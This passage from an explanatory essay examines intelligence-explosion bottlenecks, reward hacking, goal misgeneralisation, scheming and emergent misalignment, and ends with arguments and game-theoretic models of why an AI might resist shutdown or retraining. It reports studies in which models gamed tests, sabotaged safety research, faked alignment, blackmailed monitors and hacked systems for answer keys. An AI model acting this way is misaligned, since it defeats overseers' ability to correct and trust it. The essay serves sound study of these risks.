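Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also argues that a large rise in code output does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a discussion of his argument, one reader noted that if every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise would then mean that much of the extra code is wasted, or that engineers have found ways to use code in place of other work,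 such as testing many ideas instead of debating which one to choose.

### Harder ideas, slow links and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad cites bottlenecks of this kind as an objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that physical limits will stop the growth of machine intelligence.

The history of computer chips supports the first of these points. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the standard growth equation allows for this effect and can still produce accelerating growth, so Thorstad's point makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

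A bottleneck is a more immediate problem, because one slow step can hold back the rest. Whether it lasts depends on whether AI can take over that step too. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. However, Infobae notes that METR is not confident in this conclusion, and that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during its visit.

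Physical limits would prevent an intelligence explosion only if they took effect before AI became much more capable than people. Thorstad's critics can reply that nothing known in physics sets the limits that low.

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, by the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025), offers evidence that progress had already begun to slow. It reports that attempts at self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. It also compares a rise in annual research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with shrinking gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which models gained 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. METR's findings, a year later, point to acceleration. El Louadi's narrower claim about self-improvement has held up better. Even at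 Anthropic, people still direct the research, and no system has kept improving itself without them.

### Scarce computing power

Millions of AI researchers would need chips to run their experiments. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, extra researchers may only lengthen the queue. How serious this limit is depends on how far research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips soon achieves very little.

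Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting results from two models. In the basic model, labour and compute are substitutes. In the other, they are complements. That model accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute each year. Under the first result, software alone could drive an explosion, while the second suggests that a shortage of chips would stop it. Choosing between them requires knowing whether small experiments still show what works in the largest AI models.

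Chips are in demand. In August, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and compute for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The company's researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of compute has grown too, so this doesn't show that AI has overcome the shortage.

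One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much that could help. A researcher in the model recognises the best available idea with probability s and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share p of the ideas work. The chance that the next experiment succeeds is:

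s + (1 − s)p

If one idea in ten works, an ordinary researcher with s = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and a very good one with s = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, nearly five times as often. If only one idea in a hundred works, the very good researcher succeeds about eight times as often. This advantage can't exceed nine times, the ratio of their skills, however hard the problem is.

That ceiling follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. His simulated researchers can choose better experiments but can't invent new ideas or cheaper and quicker ways to test them, and a capable AI might do both. The time each test takes matters at least as much. Even a researcher who chose experiments perfectly took 902 units of time to finish in a physical field with slow tests, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. AI research is mostly digital, but training a large model can still take months, so it has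 some of the delays of a physical science.

### Models that learn from their own output

Training text is scarce, as well as compute, because AI companies have already used much of what people have written. Models can produce new text without limit, but when developers train each model only on the previous one's output, rare facts and phrasings can drop out and errors can accumulate. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and some sceptics conclude from it that AI cannot improve itself.

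Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a more careful version of the argument. A model that learns to reproduce its predecessor's output perfectly is the same model again. If it ends up different, nothing in the process ensures that it is better. The loop needs a test outside the model that can tell better from worse, such as an experiment, a proof checker or running a program to see whether it crashes.

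How much outside information is enough? In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation learns partly from outside data and partly from its predecessor. If the outside share in generation t is αₜ (alpha), the fraction of the original error that remains is:

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃) …

The outside share can shrink towards zero and still eventually remove all the error, provided it does not shrink too fast. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error is left after nine generations, and the error continues to fall towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains.

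The argument therefore counts against a closed loop in which one family of models writes the training data, proposes the changes and judges the results, but not against AI research as laboratories now practise it, where agents run real experiments and engineers check the code. Although their subtitle expresses doubt about a singularity, Zenil and colleagues accept that a system could improve itself without people if evidence from the outside world could still prove it wrong. They expect the hard part to shift from producing ideas to checking them, much as it has at Anthropic, where review now delays code changes.

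### What AI researchers expect

The people who build these systems disagree about how far the loop will go. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who accepted. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

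Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

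Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. One professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

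The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops and personal recommendations, so researchers who thought the subject silly were less likely to be invited or to accept. The interviews also took place before the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared. Still, 17 participants predicted that companies would increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, and this already looks sound, because METR needed data on unreleased models to see the full acceleration at Anthropic.

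### How to tell whether the loop sustains itself

METR measured Anthropic's pace while the company was also training with more compute and Claude was taking over a larger share of the tasks. Each task that AI takes over can raise the pace only once, so these gains stop when no tasks are left. The pace could therefore climb for years even if the loop would fade once AI did every task.

The most informative measurement would be how long software takes to double in efficiency when AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. If the doubling time kept shrinking, that would show that the loop was sustaining itself.

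A laboratory could test for a speed-up on a small scale. It would give a model a fixed number of chips and three months to improve a training method without human help. It would then train a second model with the improved method and give it the same chips and another three months to improve the method further. Suppose the first model halves the compute needed to reach a given score on tests that people had set and kept secret. If the second cuts the remaining compute by two-thirds, the loop has sped up, and if it cuts it by only a quarter, the loop has slowed down. The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment over several generations and at several model sizes, because one comparison could be luck and a method that works in small models can fail in large ones.

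## How training can produce an AI that aims at something else

The tests in that experiment have to stay secret because a model can raise its score without doing better work. Developers face the same problem whenever they train a model, since scores are one of their main ways of shaping its behavior. Ordinary training can produce an AI that aims at something nobody asked for. The AI doesn't need malice or consciousness for this, just as Good's homing missiles don't need either to pursue a target.

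### How a score turns into an aim

Developers first train a language model to predict text, by feeding it an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal settings so that it gets better at guessing what comes next. At this stage it can continue a doctor's letter or a murderer's confession, but it has not yet been trained for a particular job.

Developers then turn the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring system gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings, another AI's judgements or, in mathematics and coding, a program that checks the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers all three methods and treats reward hacking more as a general risk of such training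 than as a collection of isolated bugs.

Developers choose the tasks and the reward but don't directly write the AI's aim, so it can learn the wrong one even if every part of the process works as designed. One possible cause is *reward misspecification*, where the reward measures the wrong thing, like the tests that the engineer's agent could rig. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) deliberately used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. A model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The training algorithm reinforces these tricks just as it would good work. Human ratings can also reward the wrong thing. Claude sometimes opens an answer with a clickbait-style teaser, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* suggests that a human rater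 once scored that style highly.

Even when the reward is exactly right, a model can also learn a goal that earns the reward in training but not in a new situation. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from exploiting a bad reward by how the model scores. A model that exploits a bad reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralised would score badly in the new situation because it is competently pursuing something else.

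### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They gave the agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what they wanted. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

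An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In an ordinary level, an agent that had learned to go right would behave the same as one that had learned to go to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

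An agent that fell into the lava would have failed for lack of skill. To tell such failures from a wrong aim, the researchers compare two explanations of the path τ (tau) that an agent takes. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely that path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and the other, p_dev(τ), is how likely it would be if the agent were a mere device, following a policy that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average:

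p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a grid world small enough for researchers to calculate the probability that an agent was goal-directed, the figure was 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems, so nobody can run this test on a modern language model.

During training, going right always led to the coin, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers switched to twice as many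 keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere.

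But developers can use this fix only if they know which two aims the training has failed to separate and can score cases that separate them. This is easy with a coin, but harder with "report the truth" and "report what the checker will accept", because the training would need cases where the checker is wrong and somebody knows it. Such cases will be harder to find once an AI does work that people struggle to judge.

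### Intelligence doesn't settle the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* gives a reason not to count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to correct a mistaken aim. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the scores a chess program uses to rank positions, the program will search just as deeply for the quickest way to lose. A far more intelligent CoinRun agent might fully understand that its makers wanted the coin and still run right, since knowing what people want is different from aiming at it.

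The thesis is only about what is possible. It means we can't assume that intelligence automatically brings good aims, but it doesn't show that bad aims are likely. It also allows for a superintelligence devoted to carrying out people's instructions. To estimate which outcome is more likely, we need an argument about how developers build these systems.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, as do MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that developers can reward only the behaviour they see in training, and many different aims would produce good behaviour there. Most of those aims would lead to different behaviour in new situations, and a superintelligence would face situations very unlike its training. It would therefore probably end up with aims that nobody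 chose.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the analogy with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they offer no theory that data could prove wrong. The analogy does show that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. But unlike evolution, developers can inspect their results and adjust the process when they see a problem.

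### Counting possible goals

Much of the dispute is about MIRI's step from "most of the possible aims are wrong" to "the AI will probably have a wrong one". This kind of inference is called a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which concerns *scheming*, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith reasoned that many different goals could motivate a schemer, while an honest model needs fairly specific ones, so training could produce "more" possible schemers than honest models.

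Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of a hundred million possible pairs. Of all the possible ways to answer that get those 992 sums right, only a tiny fraction get even half of the other sums right. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, yet it could add numbers it had never seen.

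In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and still reached a solution that was 98.5% accurate on new examples. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so nobody can assume that all solutions are equally likely.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate inner goal that training could get wrong. They think it learns many habits for different circumstances, and people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. The CoinRun agent partly supports this view, since no single goal explained both its movements and its own estimates of reward. Their argument is limited, though, because the agent ran past the coin whether or not it had an inner goal.

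Defenders of the counting argument, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, reply that one should weight the possibilities by how strongly training favours them. Many more settings of a network can produce simple patterns than complicated ones, which explains why networks learn to add. They argue that most of the aims training favours would still differ from what people want. One commenter adds that an AI capable of planning could give the right answers in training whatever its goal, if it had a reason to protect that goal from correction. The commenter concedes that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of this, and that it perhaps isn't the right way to think about current language models either.

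The counting argument can't settle whether training would produce scheming without an account of what training favours, and neither side has one for systems much more capable than people. Belrose and Pope make the stronger case about counting itself. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify their estimate that the chance of it arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their case against scheming also doesn't rule out simpler errors. A network can generalise very well and still learn the wrong one of two aims that always went together in training.

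### Do current models follow instructions?

Current language models give more reason for optimism than the simple version of MIRI's argument would suggest. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, they follow instructions unlike any in their training, including instructions in other languages when the instruction training was in English. They usually understand what a request means as well as what it literally says, and would be of little use as assistants otherwise.

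Regular use also provides some evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes how Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable in his daily work. He has seen overconfidence and invented facts, but none of the deception or hacking that the same models have shown in tests. One person's experience can't rule out rare failures, and he might not notice a successful deception.

Models cheat more when they can't complete a task honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% even when instructed not to. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, cheated on 45% and 37.5% respectively. The card reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals in Mythos Preview. The model misbehaved to complete its tasks, so it had failed to learn which methods were unacceptable.

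### Bad code and broader malice

Such failures are harder to manage because a fault trained into a model on one narrow task can spread to others, as Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hit man.

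Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The rate was as high as 50% for the more powerful GPT-4.1, according to MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026). Training on number sequences generated by an AI instructed to be evil had a similar effect, so the training data didn't have to be code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on two OpenAI models and two Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

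When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general. This suggests that the original model had learned something about the sort of character who would slip security holes into a stranger's program. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this by comparing the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after such training. They identified several patterns that correspond to a "misaligned persona", one of which controlled the misalignment most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

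These results fit poorly with the prediction that training will produce alien aims. The models behaved like stock villains from human writing, and only some of the time, so they were hardly pursuing a stable goal. Some researchers, including Yudkowsky, thought the finding might be good news, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a little bad training makes a model bad in general, a little good training might do the opposite. But this sensitivity also means that developers can change a model's whole character by accident.

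### When a model learns to cheat

Betley's team deliberately chose harmful examples. Researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research then investigated whether reward hacking, which developers don't intend, could have a similar effect. CyberScoop reports that they released the study on 21 November 2025. They gave a model that had learned to predict text information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments used to develop Claude. They rewarded the model for programs that passed the tests, whether or not those programs solved the problem.

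The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When it did, its misconduct rose sharply on all their measures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model sabotaged safety research, cooperated with imaginary hackers, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human ratings improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when coding or acting as an agent.

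Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, a summary of the paper, reports that when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, its final misalignment fell by roughly 75–90%, even though it still cheated more than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict instructions against cheating had the opposite effect, making the model more likely to sabotage and lie.

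This makes sense if the model learns from the relation between its instructions and the reward. A model rewarded for cheating when its instructions forbid it gets practice in disobeying, whereas the same behaviour is obedient if the instructions allow it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related use of the technique, in which researchers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later without being asked.

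Jose and Stastny independently tested the main result on Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. As the model learned to cheat on the 103 coding problems, it became more willing, in invented scenarios, to blackmail people who planned to monitor it or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Giving the model permission to cheat reduced its misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. But they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the same method, so developers can't yet rely on it.

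The researchers also tried giving permission to cheat in advance. Before the coding training, they trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

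Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, repeated the idea on a larger scale at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments they knew could be cheated. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Unlike Betley's models, the trained model appeared aligned when there was no visible grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

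Astral Codex Ten finds this somewhat reassuring, because the damage seemed confined to tasks that the model expected someone to grade. But this also makes the damage hard to find, and one of the researchers noted that ordinary alignment tests barely revealed the problem. After Claude models took part in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic likewise found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added a hacking exercise that a model can't finish without exceeding its limits.

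## Why an AI might resist being corrected or switched off

Many researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI would try to stop people from retraining it or switching it off, even if nobody had trained it to resist. They argue that almost any goal would give an AI a practical reason to stay on, even if it had no instinct for survival, because it can do little towards the goal once somebody has switched it off.

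### The argument from instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced AI will tend to protect itself from harm, improve itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called "drives". He thought almost all systems would also protect their goals from modification.

An AI would have a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown, because either could stop it from achieving its current goals. If an AI's only goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, retraining it to make staples would lead to fewer paperclips. The AI might be content making staples afterwards, but it would have to decide whether to allow the retraining while it still had the old goal.

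Nick Bostrom turned the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Applied to shutdown, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
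2. An AI is likely to pursue whatever makes it more likely to achieve its goal.
3. An AI with any of these goals is therefore likely to try to avoid shutdown.

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Facebook, disputes this view. He holds that machines have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody builds one in, and that people who expect one are projecting human nature onto computers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) answers this kind of objection with co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee has to stay on long enough to bring it, even if the robot doesn't care whether it exists.

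LeCun may well be right that machines lack a survival instinct, but an AI could have a reason to resist being switched off without one. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on until it has delivered the coffee, but no reason to do so afterwards. How hard an AI would resist depends on how much it could gain by running for longer and on what else it values.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against premise 2 by appealing to an agent's other values. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise find it useful to stay on and still accept shutdown out of respect for what people want. Thorstad adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a catastrophe for humanity would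 also ruin many of the goals an AI might have. An AI with such goals would have a reason to stop if people warned it that continuing would cause a catastrophe.

The argument therefore depends on which goals AI systems are likely to have. Several researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by proving that most possible goals would give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Three end states and six sets of rewards

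*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known proof. In a simple version, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, in which the agent is switched off. The right door leads to a corridor, where the agent can choose between two other end states, A and B. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, so only the reward there matters.

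There are six ways to share out rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among the three end states:

| Reward for being off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left (off) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left (off) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

In four of the six cases, the agent does best by staying on. The right door is the better choice more often only because it leads to more end states where the highest reward might be. Nothing in the example gives the agent a wish to survive. If the right door led to 99 end states, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

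Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of environments, most reward functions favour choices that keep more outcomes available. They start with any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. If the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, with the same structure but different labels, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions. In many environments shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it.

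They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change where it starts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into a rate per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is 1/2. The power of the corridor is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

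Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, is a larger example. Turner and colleagues kept the rules of movement but replaced the usual score with other possible rewards. Under most of these rewards, the best strategy was still to avoid the ghosts, because being caught would leave Pac-Man stuck on the "game over" screen, unable to reach thousands of other outcomes.

### From most goals to likely goals

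The proof concerns *optimal policies*, the best possible ways to collect a given reward in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe the full state of their world. Turner and colleagues expect, but did not prove, that their main conclusions also apply to such systems.

They also define power much more broadly than power over people. An agent that keeps its options open so it can save whales or cure diseases is seeking power by this definition. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but admit that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why such agents would disempower anyone.

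*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theorems from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. It predicts that, for most reward functions, trained policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward used in training. Trained policies may not optimise that reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin, even though reaching it had been the only source of reward in training.

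In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to cover trained agents directly. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. They then considered an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to states it has never visited. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Both functions fit the training equally well because training included neither state. As the number of such states grows, the chance that the agent shuts down approaches zero.

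Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they could do many things with it. Similarly, an AI that has learned to obey stop commands in many settings will probably obey one in a new setting. Belrose and Pope made much the same objection to the counting argument for scheming, and it is strong here too. But it doesn't show that an AI will learn the right lesson from training, particularly if training contained few stop commands.

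Thorstad has a similar complaint about Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a set of values that favours robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would produce many more sets of values that favour crime, without making him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward.

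Thorstad also suggests that developers could get around the theorem by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the two-door example, replacing the one off state with ten such states would make the left door best in ten out of twelve cases. If AI systems really followed the number of available states, people could easily remove the danger by luring them into Dreamland. But a clever AI might see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. In that case, the number of states wouldn't determine its choice, and the theorem would be little help in predicting whether it would accept shutdown.

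In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an AI's desires are chosen at random. He found that rational agents would still lean towards some choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their present desires. This supports the worry about retraining. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI would seek power harmfully without assuming more about what it wants.

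Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the change doesn't make the agent fail to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about the agent after the change, but developers have to deal with an AI that still has the old goal and can anticipate being retrained.

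Another version of the argument is meant to hold whatever an AI wants. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out that plan would almost certainly kill everybody. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post that quotes him, objects that an AI doesn't pick plans at random, and that its choice depends on what it has learned to value.

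### The off-switch game

All these arguments assume that the AI has a fixed goal and knows what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would happen if the AI wanted to do what is best for a human but wasn't sure what that was.

In the off-switch game, a robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling the human what it proposes to do and letting her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

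Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to leave the off switch alone. It expects the action to be good, but the human's decision gives it useful information about whether that is true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

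People make mistakes, however. If the human errs at a rate e, she wrongly stops some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If she errs half the time, her choice is unrelated to whether the action is good, and deferring is worth only 1, so the robot has no reason to let her switch it off.

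The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot believes with probability p that the action is good, and p is at least one half, it should defer only when e is less than 1 − p. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
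|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

An AI that is certain of its aim gains nothing by deferring to a supervisor who never makes mistakes, and loses something by deferring to one who does. An AI that thinks people often make mistakes may also stop deferring, even if it is very unsure of its aim. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

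In a more realistic version of the game, the action can have any value, and the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and variance σ² (sigma squared), so a larger σ² means that it is less sure. Its incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is:

Δ = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The robot defers to the human, letting her decide whether to allow its action or switch it off, if Δ, its incentive to defer, is positive. Her responsiveness is how much more likely she is to allow an action when it gets slightly better. The robot's uncertainty about what is good for her makes deferring more attractive only if her decisions reflect what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about bell curves and types of error, and finds that the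 robot's choice always depends on five statistics.

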